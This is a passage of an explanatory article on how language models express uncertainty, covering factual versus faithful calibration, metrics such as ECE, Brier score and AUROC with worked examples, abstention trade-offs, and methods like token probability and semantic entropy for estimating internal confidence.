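# Expressed Uncertainty and Factual Calibration in Language Models

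## Accuracy, internal confidence, expressed confidence and what readers infer

When a language model answers a factual question, its wording also conveys a degree of certainty. "Barack Obama was born in 1961" expresses certainty, "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure" expresses doubt, and "1961 (80% confident)" gives the confidence as a number. Researchers study whether readers should believe these signals. They can count how often answers stated with a given level of confidence are correct, or measure how much more likely the model was to give that answer than others. The two checks often give different results, and much of the research concerns the difference.

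### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example in which the text is "So long and thanks for" and the model assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The program picks one token, adds it to the text, and computes a new set of probabilities. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) uses the notation p(v<sub>t</sub> | v<sub><t</sub>, θ) for the distribution from which each token v<sub>t</sub> is drawn, where v<sub><t</sub> stands for all the earlier tokens and θ for the parameters, the numbers set by training. The model answers a question in the same way, with the question as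 the opening text. After "Who wrote the book 'The Origin of Species'?" one would expect a high probability for "Charles", and then for "Darwin" once "Charles" has been added.

Programs usually pick the token by sampling, which means drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. With "all" at 0.44, about 44 of a hundred runs would continue with "all". Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so a small difference near the start can grow, and the same question can yield "1961" on one run and "1962" on the next. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the program always takes the most probable token, which in theory makes the answer repeatable, but in practice it often still varies. Willison (2025) quotes the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which explains that a server handles many users' requests together in batches, and that the results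 shift as the batch size changes with the load. The variation from sampling is useful because repeated draws show how the model spreads its probability over different answers.

### Four quantities

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. A single answer is either right or wrong, so a figure such as 60% describes a set of answers.

Internal confidence is how strongly a model favours an answer. Researchers estimate it from token probabilities, from the model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output) or from the agreement of repeated samples. The term is statistical and doesn't imply that the model feels sure. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) pointed out in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that token probabilities are a flawed measure because they reflect uncertainty about the wording as well as about the claim. For example, "Paris", "It's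 Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all give the same answer, but each may have a low probability even if the model never names another city.

Repeated sampling can estimate a model's internal confidence. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) puts one question to a model many times, uses a second model to reduce each reply to a short answer, and takes the share of the most common answer as the confidence. If seven replies out of ten mean Paris, two Rome and one Berlin, the internal confidence in Paris is 0.7. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) uses a looser rule, drawing 20 further answers and counting the share that do not contradict the original one. Under that rule, "Hawaii" and "Honolulu, Hawaii" agree about where Obama was born, whereas a rule that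 required identical meaning would count them as different answers.

Expressed confidence is the certainty that the generated text conveys. A model can express it as a score or percentage (numerical confidence) or through wording, including hedges, which are words and phrases such as "probably" or "I think" that weaken commitment to a claim. A plain statement with no hedge also expresses high confidence. One reply can express different levels of confidence in different claims. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, give the example "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961", which states his profession firmly but hedges his birth year. They therefore score each claim separately before averaging over the reply.

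Perceived confidence is the chance of being right that a reader infers from the text. It is closely related to expressed confidence, and some measures combine the two. Yona and colleagues, for example, define the decisiveness of a claim as the probability that a reader would assign to it based on the response alone, and they use a language model to estimate that probability. The score approximates a typical reader's judgment, but actual readers vary. In the survey data they used as a check, people assigned a range of percentages to the same hedging phrase. A model's hedge could therefore match its internal confidence and still mislead some readers.

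### Lack of knowledge and ambiguity in the question

Samples can disagree because the model lacks the answer or because the question has no single answer. Statisticians call uncertainty from lack of knowledge epistemic, and uncertainty from chance or ambiguity aleatoric. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with two examples. Nobody can predict the toss of a fair coin with better than 50% accuracy, however much they learn about coins. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but can find out from a dictionary (it means head). For a language model, the missing information might come from further training or, as the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes, from suitable examples in the prompt.

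In ordinary questions, aleatoric uncertainty comes more often from ambiguity than from chance events such as coin flips. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) notes that a model may have learned the answer and still give varied replies, because the question is ambiguous or because several phrasings are equally correct. Yona and colleagues show why the wording of a reply should depend on the cause of the uncertainty. A good reply to a question about when *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* came out would give 4 November 2001 as the date if the user means the global premiere. If a model has a weak grasp of when an airline first served a meal in flight, it should say, "I'm not sure, but I think it was in 1908." (Their appendix uses the labels "epistemic" and "aleatoric" the opposite way round from Hüllermeier and Waegeman.) An even split between two dates produces the same agreement score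 whether the question is ambiguous or the model lacks the knowledge. Yona and colleagues therefore removed ambiguous questions from their tests, so that disagreement among samples would mostly reflect missing knowledge.

Researchers dispute how firm the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, show that published definitions contradict each other even in a simple example, where someone knows only that a coin has either two heads or two tails. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement among the remaining explanations, it is at its maximum, because the two explanations predict opposite results. If it means the number of explanations still possible, it is close to zero, because only two are left. Their review also covers experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty were strongly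 correlated, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. The distinction also depends on whether a program can ask questions. The ambiguity in the Harry Potter question is irreducible if the program must reply at once, but disappears if it can ask the user which release they mean. The distinction is still a good guide to what a reply should contain, but the evidence that the two kinds of uncertainty can be measured separately is much weaker.

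### Factual and faithful calibration

Factual calibration is agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are correct. If a model attaches 80% confidence to each of a hundred answers and about eighty are correct, it is factually calibrated at that level. The same test applies to internal and expressed confidence. Calibration can only be measured over a set of answers, and the result depends on the set. Nakkiran and colleagues stress that their definition is relative to a particular distribution of questions, so good calibration on trivia does not guarantee the same on mathematics.

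Faithful calibration is agreement between expressed confidence and internal confidence, whether or not the answer is correct. One can judge it for each claim by comparing how certain the wording sounds with how strongly the model favours the claim. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) explain that if the wording were faithful, "I am confident" would mean that the model would probably give the same answer again, and "I am uncertain" would mean that it might well give a conflicting one.

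If a model's internal confidence is factually calibrated, text that reports it faithfully is factually calibrated too. When the internal confidence is miscalibrated, faithfulness and factual calibration require different wording.

### Three cases

Suppose that a model answers a question ten times and six of the replies agree. Suppose also that answers with this level of agreement are right 60% of the time, and that the reply shown to the user begins with "certainly". Internal confidence is 0.6 and matches accuracy, so the model's probabilities are in order. The wording conveys something near 1.0. It is unfaithful, because it overstates the internal confidence by about 0.4, and it is overconfident by the same amount against the facts: of a hundred users who get such a reply, about forty read "certainly" in front of an error. "Probably" would go a long way towards repairing both faults. (Ten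 samples make a rough gauge. A model whose true rate of agreement is 0.6 will show four or fewer matches, or eight or more, about one time in three.)

If all ten samples agree on a wrong answer and the model states it firmly, the reply is faithful, because the wording and the internal confidence are both high, but it is factually wrong. Yona, Geva and Matias call such errors "honest mistakes" and argue that only better knowledge in the model can remove them. One such error does not prove that the model is miscalibrated, because even answers that deserve 95% confidence are wrong one time in twenty. But if the model's unanimous answers are right only, say, 70% of the time, the model is overconfident. Faithful wording then passes all of that overconfidence on to the reader and does not help them judge whether the claim is true.

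In the remaining case, a model says it is "about 60% sure" of every answer. Suppose it answers 100 questions. On fifty of them its internal confidence is 0.9 and it gets 45 right; on the other fifty its internal confidence is 0.3 and it gets 15 right. It gets 60 of the 100 right, so its expressed confidence is perfectly calibrated in the factual sense. But expressed confidence differs from internal confidence by 0.3 on every answer, and it doesn't help the reader decide which answers to check, even though the model's internal confidence could have. Yona, Geva and Matias use the same constant, 0.6, to show that calibration does not imply discrimination, which is the ability of a confidence score to rank correct answers above wrong ones.

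### Where the ideas came from

Calibration began as a test of human judgement. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. Psychologists gave the same test to people answering general-knowledge questions and found that their confidence routinely exceeded their accuracy. Machine-learning researchers later applied the idea to the probabilities that neural networks assign to their outputs.

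Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, studied confidence in a model's wording rather than in its probabilities. They put trivia questions to BlenderBot, a chatbot built for casual conversation, and had people label its replies for correctness and for how confident they sounded. The chatbot got under 5% of the questions right but answered 29% of them confidently, and only 14% of those confident answers were correct. A separate predictor, trained on the chatbot's internal representations, was much better than the chatbot's phrasing at indicating which answers were likely to be right, so the model contained useful information about correctness that its phrasing did not reflect. What Mielke and colleagues called "linguistic calibration" is factual calibration applied to confidence expressed in words.

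Lin and colleagues then trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to state its own confidence. They used about 10,000 arithmetic problems with GPT-3's own answers, each labelled with the share of problems of that type that GPT-3 got right. The trained model's stated confidence, given as percentages or words, stayed moderately calibrated on new kinds of problem. On questions with several correct answers, the mean squared error of its stated percentages was 22.0 (on a scale of 0 to 100), against 37.4 for the probability of the answer's tokens. On multiplication and division, the token probability had the lower error, at 10.4 against 15.5.

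Lin and colleagues' method has a weakness similar to that of constant hedging. Its confidence labels described types of problem rather than individual answers, so an easy question such as 10 × 10 could receive a low label because GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong. They also noted that a calibrated model may not be reporting its internal state honestly, since it could be imitating a well-calibrated person. They thought this unlikely for GPT-3, because its calibration held up across varied problems and it struggles with different arithmetic problems than humans do.

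In 2024 Yona and colleagues judged a model's expressed confidence against its internal confidence. They gave two reasons for separating this kind of faithfulness from correctness. First, models are trained to predict text, while factual calibration requires them to sort their true claims from their false ones. A model that cannot do this can be calibrated only by hedging every claim equally. Second, they imagined a model that had learned a falsehood from conspiracy channels and strongly favoured it. Hedging to match the low accuracy of such claims would misrepresent the model's internal confidence.

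The second argument has a drawback, because a user who receives the firm falsehood is worse off than one who receives the hedge. Faithfulness therefore supplements factual calibration but cannot replace it. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) likewise present it as a complement to making models more knowledgeable. Progress on one standard also does not ensure progress on the other. Liu and colleagues compared the two across 16 models and ten sets of questions, and found that established techniques for improving factual calibration can make a model's wording less faithful.

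## Scoring confidence against correct answers

Testing factual calibration requires a stated or internal confidence score between 0 and 1 for each answer, and a judgement of whether the answer is correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) that most question sets in use already provide both. But they found no calibration results in the technical reports or model cards for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

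The usual measures are expected calibration error (ECE), the Brier score and AUROC. They can rank two models' confidence scores differently.

### One example, three measures

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states 90% confidence in 80 of its answers and gets 64 of them right. It states 60% confidence in the other 20 and gets 12 right. Altogether, 76 answers are right and 24 are wrong.

ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. Researchers divide the scale from 0 to 1 into intervals called bins, sort the answers into them, and calculate

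ECE = Σ<sub>m</sub> (n<sub>m</sub> / N) × |acc<sub>m</sub> − conf<sub>m</sub>|

where N is the number of answers, n<sub>m</sub> the number in bin m, acc<sub>m</sub> the share of those that are correct, and conf<sub>m</sub> their average confidence. The answers at 90% are right 80% of the time, a gap of 0.1, and the answers at 60% have no gap. ECE is therefore 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.08, where zero would be perfect.

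The formula uses absolute gaps, so it does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. A reliability diagram shows the difference by plotting each bin as a point, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. Points on the diagonal indicate calibration, points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. In the example, the answers at 90% fall at (0.9, 0.8), below the diagonal, and the answers at 60% fall on it.

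The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ<sub>i</sub> (p<sub>i</sub> − y<sub>i</sub>)²

where p<sub>i</sub> is the confidence in answer i, and y<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A correct answer at 90% adds only 0.01 to the sum, but a wrong one adds 0.81. The 16 wrong answers at 90% therefore account for 12.96 of the total of 18.4, and dividing by 100 gives a score of 0.184. Lower is better. The Brier score is a "proper scoring rule", which means that a model gets its best expected score by stating the true probability that its answer is correct. ECE lacks this property.

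AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on how the scores rank the answers. It is the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) gives the version with half credit for ties, which amounts to

AUROC = (W + T/2) / P

where P is the number of pairs made of one correct and one wrong answer, W the number of pairs in which the correct answer has the higher confidence, and T the number of ties. The example has 76 × 24 = 1,824 pairs. In 64 × 8 = 512 of them the correct answer is at 90% and the wrong one at 60%. Another 1,120 are ties. AUROC is (512 + 560) / 1,824, or about 0.59, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

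### Calibration without discrimination

Now suppose another model gives the same 100 answers but states 76% confidence in every one. All its answers fall into one bin with no gap between confidence and accuracy, so its ECE is 0. Its Brier score is 0.76 × 0.24² + 0.24 × 0.76² = 0.182. Every pair of answers is tied in confidence, so its AUROC is 0.5.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
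|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on 80 answers, 60% on 20 | 0.08 | 0.184 | 0.59 |
| 76% on every answer | 0 | 0.182 | 0.50 |
| 80% on 80 answers, 60% on 20 | 0 | 0.176 | 0.59 |

The constant score has a lower ECE than the original example and a slightly lower Brier score. But with a constant score, a user with time to check only 20 answers would have to pick them at random and would find about five of the 24 errors, whereas the 20 answers marked 60% in the original example contain eight. The last row of the table replaces "90%" with "80%" in the original example, which removes the calibration error, keeps the ranking and gives the lowest Brier score.

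The Brier score can be split to show both effects. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, use a standard decomposition from weather forecasting:

Brier = reliability error − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability error is the average squared difference between confidence and accuracy, so it measures miscalibration. Resolution is the average squared difference between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, so it measures discrimination. Uncertainty is a(1 − a), where a is the overall accuracy, so it doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence. For the original example, the sum is 0.008 − 0.0064 + 0.1824 = 0.184. The model's overconfidence raises the sum slightly more than its weak discrimination lowers it.

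Alves and Vermeersch found the same pattern in a real model. They gave 10,705 questions to a Google model with 2 billion parameters, which got about 81% right. When they asked it to state its confidence, the scores had an ECE of 0.07, among the lowest of the eight methods they compared, but an AUROC of only 0.57. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether the answer is correct. The probe had a worse ECE, at 0.22, but a better AUROC, at 0.88.

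They then looked for a threshold above which 95% of answers would be correct, so that a company could use those answers without review. The probe's scores allowed such a threshold, and 62% of the answers passed it, but no threshold on the stated scores reached the target. The probe's poor calibration was easy to correct with Platt scaling, which fits a rising curve from scores to observed accuracy. This cut its ECE to 0.006 without changing the order of the answers. The evidence comes from one small model, and about 98% of the questions came with a passage that contained the answer. On the 164 questions without a passage, the probe had no clear advantage over asking the model to judge its own answer.

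Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) made a larger comparison in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, testing 80 models on a broad multiple-choice exam. They also concluded that a well-calibrated model is not necessarily good at discrimination, which means giving its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones.

Researchers disagree about whether calibration or ranking matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment because it does not show whether the confidence numbers match how often the answers are correct. A model could add the same amount to all its scores and keep the same AUROC. Alves and Vermeersch reply, in effect, that rescaling can correct miscalibration but cannot improve a ranking. Which matters more depends on who uses the score. Rescaling requires graded answers to similar questions, which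 a company that filters thousands of answers can collect. Someone who reads "90% sure" in a chat cannot rescale anything, so the number has to be accurate already. Even for a company, the rescaling may stop fitting when the questions change. Answers the probe scored above 0.5 were 95% correct on familiar types of question but 88% correct on six new question sets.

### Weaknesses of ECE

ECE depends on the choice of bins because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 60% confidence and gets 45 right, then gives 50 at 90% confidence and gets 30 right. With ten equal-width bins, each group falls in its own bin with a gap of 0.3 between confidence and accuracy, so ECE is 0.3. With two bins split at 0.5, all the answers fall in the same bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, so ECE is 0.

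In practice, changing the number of bins has a smaller effect on ECE, but it can still matter. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports an average ECE of 0.133 with five bins and 0.156 with twenty for the same confidence scores. The problem is worse when a model states only a few confidence values. According to *Rescaling confidence* (2026), GPT-5.2 mostly stated 90%, 95% or 100%, and its ECE differed by up to about 13% between ten and twenty bins, because moving a bin boundary can move many answers to a different bin at once.

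Changing the number of bins can also nearly erase a difference between methods. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared stated confidence with a probe on 842 questions. Stated confidence had a clearly lower ECE with fifteen bins (0.037 versus 0.050), but the two were almost equal with ten (0.033 versus 0.034).

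The same experiment shows how scores that barely vary can have a low ECE. Ghosh and colleagues also measured agreement among repeated samples, which had twice the ECE of stated confidence (0.068 against 0.033, with ten bins), but also twice the resolution and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). The models answered only 28% of the questions correctly, and stated confidence, after calibration, stayed close to that figure. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, it never rose above 0.50, even for correct answers.

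ECE also depends on overall accuracy. A model that always states 95% has an ECE of 0.01 on questions it gets right 94% of the time, and 0.45 on questions it gets right half the time. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence can look deceptively well calibrated when accuracy is high. ECE may therefore improve only because the questions were easier or the model knew more.

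The Brier score avoids bins, but it too depends on accuracy, through its uncertainty term. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used it to score the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Scores ran from 0.103 to 0.367, and five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing among four options and stating 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and a human volunteer scored almost the same (0.103 and 0.105), although the model got 82.7% of the questions right and the volunteer 70.5%. If each had stated a constant confidence equal to their accuracy, the model would have scored about 0.143 and the volunteer about 0.208. Judging answers individually therefore improved the volunteer's score by much more than the model's.

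The measures become hard to interpret at very low accuracy. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) describes a model that got 23.1% of four-option questions in Chinese right, slightly worse than guessing, with an average confidence of 23.2%. Such uniformly low confidence on mostly wrong answers produces a good Brier score, but it doesn't help identify the correct ones.

### How well confidence separates right from wrong

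Yona, Geva and Matias collected AUROC values from earlier research and found that most values for factual questions were between 0.70 and 0.85. Farquhar and colleagues, for example, used semantic entropy, which measures how widely repeated answers spread over different meanings, and got an average of 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. Values for biographies written by GPT-4o-mini ranged from 0.68 to 0.72.

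Newer results vary more widely. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) compares several methods on answers from GPT-4.1. One method asks the model whether its answer is true and uses the probability of "true" as the score. It reached 0.90 on science exam questions but only 0.63 on SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions. The best methods reached 0.91 and 0.78 on the same sets. For *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) asked 33 models to state their confidence on a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. AUROC ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, a very small Google model, to 0.806 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) reports values from 0.766 to 0.901 on medical exam questions for 13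 models that return probabilities instead of text.

AUROC can rise for different reasons, so these figures need careful interpretation. It rose from 0.708 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.798 for Opus 4.5, which Cacioli attributes to better recognition of errors. On questions that Opus 4.1 had answered wrongly with high confidence and Opus 4.5 still got wrong, average confidence fell from 89 to 81. AUROC rose even more between Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, from 0.565 to 0.771, but mainly because the newer model correctly answered 83% of the questions that the older one had confidently got wrong. Its confidence hardly fell on the errors that remained, so users get little more warning of them.

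A score can also have a high AUROC without depending on the model's answer. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated a score that reflected only how hard each question was. It reached an AUROC of 0.83 and an ECE of 0.01. Such a score can help decide which questions need checking, but it cannot help choose between two answers to the same question.

AUROC estimates are also less precise for accurate models, since they make few errors. Cacioli split 1,500 questions into six subject groups, which left a median of only 20 errors per model and group. The 95% intervals had a median width of 0.20, enough to cover the difference between a weak score and a good one.

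### The cost of abstention

A program can use a model's confidence to decide when to abstain, withholding every answer whose confidence falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold removes wrong answers, but usually removes correct ones too. The ROC curve, whose area AUROC measures, plots the share of correct answers that remain at each threshold against the share of wrong answers that remain. In the worked example, withholding the answers given at 60% confidence leaves 84% of the correct answers and 67% of the wrong ones.

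Yona, Geva and Matias used a simulation to estimate how many correct answers are lost when low-confidence answers are withheld to reduce errors. They generated 25,000 artificial answers, a quarter of them wrong, and drew confidence scores for correct and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions. They then adjusted the scores to be almost perfectly calibrated, so that any remaining loss came from weak discrimination. Cutting errors from 25% to 5% means withholding four out of five wrong answers. At an AUROC of 0.71, this also discarded 52% of the correct answers. At 0.85 it discarded about 28%, and the loss fell below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more, which is higher than any of the values above.

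The 5% target is a share of all questions, including those that the model declines. Out of 100 questions, a model with an AUROC of 0.71 would answer 75 correctly and 25 incorrectly before abstention. With abstention, it would answer 36 correctly and 5 incorrectly and decline the other 59. About 12% of the answers it still gave would be wrong, so a user who wanted a 5% error rate among those answers would lose even more correct ones. Yona, Geva and Matias cite this loss as a reason for models to hedge uncertain answers instead of withholding them.

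The exact losses depend on the shape of the simulated distributions as well as on AUROC. In Alves and Vermeersch's experiment, four methods had the same AUROC of 0.80, yet the share of answers they could accept at 95% accuracy ranged from 9% to 23%. AUROC averages over all thresholds, while the share accepted under a strict accuracy target depends only on how many errors are among the highest-scoring answers. Yona, Geva and Matias therefore recommend publishing the whole trade-off curve instead of a single number.

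Some public rankings now take abstention into account. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, adds points for correct answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and does not penalise declining. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, ranks Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on the test. On the firm's live leaderboard, *All evaluations*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, while Gemini 4 Carbon and its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, share the lowest "hallucination rate", at 4%. This rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model either got wrong or declined. LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, comes next at 8%, because a model that knows little can still score well on this measure by declining most questions.

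Counting the correct answers a model loses by abstaining requires knowing what it would have answered. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compares models' initial answers with their later decisions to abstain. In all sixteen combinations of model and question set, models abstained more often when their first answer had been wrong. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, first answered 91% of 1,000 SimpleQA questions correctly, then withheld 29.2% of its wrong answers and 7.6% of its correct ones. Because correct answers were much more common, it withheld about 69 correct answers and 26 wrong ones, and the error rate among its remaining answers fell only from 8.9% to 7.0%.

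## Estimating a model's internal confidence

Researchers can only estimate a model's internal confidence, and different methods often give different results for the same answer. The methods also need different kinds of access to the model, so someone outside the company that built it can use only some of them.

### The probability of the chosen option

Multiple-choice questions are the simplest case. The researcher lists the options with letters, so that each possible answer is a single token such as "B". The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The researcher keeps only the logits of the option letters and turns them into probabilities:

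p<sub>i</sub> = exp(z<sub>i</sub> / T) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(z<sub>j</sub> / T)

where z<sub>i</sub> is the logit of option i and T is the temperature, normally 1. If three options have logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the model's internal confidence in the first option is 0.67.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) tested this method on Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of questions, as long as the prompt displayed the lettered options. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration, because the models chose that option too rarely. The probabilities always add up to 1, so they measure the model's preference among the listed options, and one can be high even if every option is wrong.

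Post-training can also distort these probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained with human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, but that raising T to 2.5 largely corrected this on three sets of questions. In the example above, T = 2.5 changes the probabilities to 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21, which keeps the order of the options but lowers the confidence in the first. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of score for 30 newer models. The score was often close to 1 in instruction-tuned models, which leaves little variation between questions.

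### Token probability in free text

A free-text answer consists of many tokens. Multiplying their probabilities gives the probability of the exact sequence, but this product shrinks as the answer gets longer. Five tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.59, and twenty give 0.12. Researchers therefore often average the logarithms of the probabilities instead:

(1/N) × Σ<sub>i</sub> log p(s<sub>i</sub> | s<sub><i</sub>, x)

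where x is the question, s<sub>i</sub> the i-th token of the answer and N the number of tokens. Converted back from logarithms, the average is 0.9 for both lengths. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, note that this correction has worked in practice but has little theoretical justification. It can also hide doubt about the one word that matters. If a ten-token sentence has nine routine tokens at 0.99 and a name at 0.3, the average is 0.88.

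As Lin and colleagues pointed out, token probability also mixes confidence in a fact with confidence in a phrasing. Kuhn and colleagues give an example in which a model, asked for the capital of France, assigns 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". The most probable string has a probability of only 0.5, although the two strings that mean Paris total 0.9. Entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, is 0.94 over the three strings but 0.33 over the two meanings. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) adds that token probability alone cannot distinguish a lack of knowledge from ambiguity in the question.

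### Asking the model whether its answer is true

Kadavath and colleagues avoided the problem of phrasing by turning free text back into a multiple-choice question. The model answers the question, and a new prompt then repeats the question with the model's answer and asks whether that answer is (A) true or (B) false. The probability the model assigns to "A" is the confidence score, known as P(True). *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) uses a yes/no version, in which the score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

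Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%. Twenty examples improved its calibration. Showing the model five of its own samples also helped with short answers. For example, when the model judged whether James Monroe was the third US president, the prompt would list Thomas Jefferson twice and Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each. Models still found it harder to judge their own answers than answers written by people, because the answers a model produces are ones it already rates as plausible.

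How well P(True) separates right from wrong answers depends heavily on the model and the questions, as the GPT-4.1 results above showed. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) found an average of 0.698 on older open models, with signs that larger models did better.

### Agreement among repeated samples

Agreement is the share of repeated samples that give the same answer, and measuring it doesn't require token probabilities. The score is coarse when there are few samples. For example, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness* draws three samples and compares them with the answer at temperature zero, so the score has only four possible values.

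The score also depends on the sampling temperature. A low temperature makes samples agree more often, even though the model's knowledge is the same. A high temperature shows more of the alternatives but makes the samples less accurate. Kuhn and colleagues got the best separation of right and wrong answers at a temperature of 0.5, whereas earlier work had used 1.0.

Agreement also ignores how the remaining samples are spread. If six samples out of ten agree, the score is 0.6 whether the other four all give the same rival answer or four different ones. *From Sampling to Cognition* (Li, He et al., 2026) makes a similar objection to using the share of correct samples as a measure of confidence, and adds the diversity of the wrong answers and the model's abstentions to the measure.

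### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy takes the whole spread into account. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further. It has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question, usually ten.
2. Group them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a second language model checks.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, SE = −Σ<sub>c</sub> p<sub>c</sub> ln p<sub>c</sub>, where p<sub>c</sub> is the probability of meaning c.

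In the simplest version, p<sub>c</sub> is the share of samples with that meaning. Suppose that ten samples fall into three meanings, with 6, 3 and 1 samples:

SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

Semantic entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when all the samples agree in meaning, and its maximum for ten samples is ln 10, or 2.30 nats, when all ten differ. A split of 6 and 4 gives 0.67 nats, while a split of 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1 gives 1.23, so semantic entropy differs between the two cases even though their agreement scores are equal.

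The choice of formula also affects the entropy estimate. Kuhn and colleagues averaged −ln p<sub>c</sub> over the meanings without weighting each meaning by its probability, while Farquhar and colleagues used the weighted form. With shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the unweighted average is 1.34 and the weighted average is 0.90.

A model's sampled answers tend to vary more in meaning when it is wrong. In Kuhn and colleagues' tests on trivia questions, ten samples contained an average of 1.89 distinct meanings when the model was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated from token sequences.

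The grouping step can go wrong. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some of the sampled answers were "1998" while others were "1 October 1998". The program counted these compatible answers as different meanings and reported uncertainty.

### Identical wrong answers

If all ten samples give the same answer, there is one meaning with a probability of 1, and semantic entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0, whether the answer is right or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not help with consistent errors, such as misconceptions learned from the training data.

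These errors are common in some models. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) found in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* that many trivia answers from Qwen3 4B, a small open model, including many wrong ones, had near-zero entropy. This makes entropy less useful for finding errors, but it may still be a correct estimate of internal confidence, because the model does strongly favour the wrong answer.

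An estimate of internal confidence is specific to the wording of the prompt. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) selected questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly, then asked them after a short introduction, such as a childlike request for help with a school project. Some answers became wrong, and between 10% and 40% of those still had high certainty, above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. *HACK* (2025) reports a similar range, 9% to 43%. A model can therefore be confident of the right answer under one prompt and of a wrong answer under another, and ten samples from one prompt do not show how the answer would change under a different one.

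### Probes trained on activations

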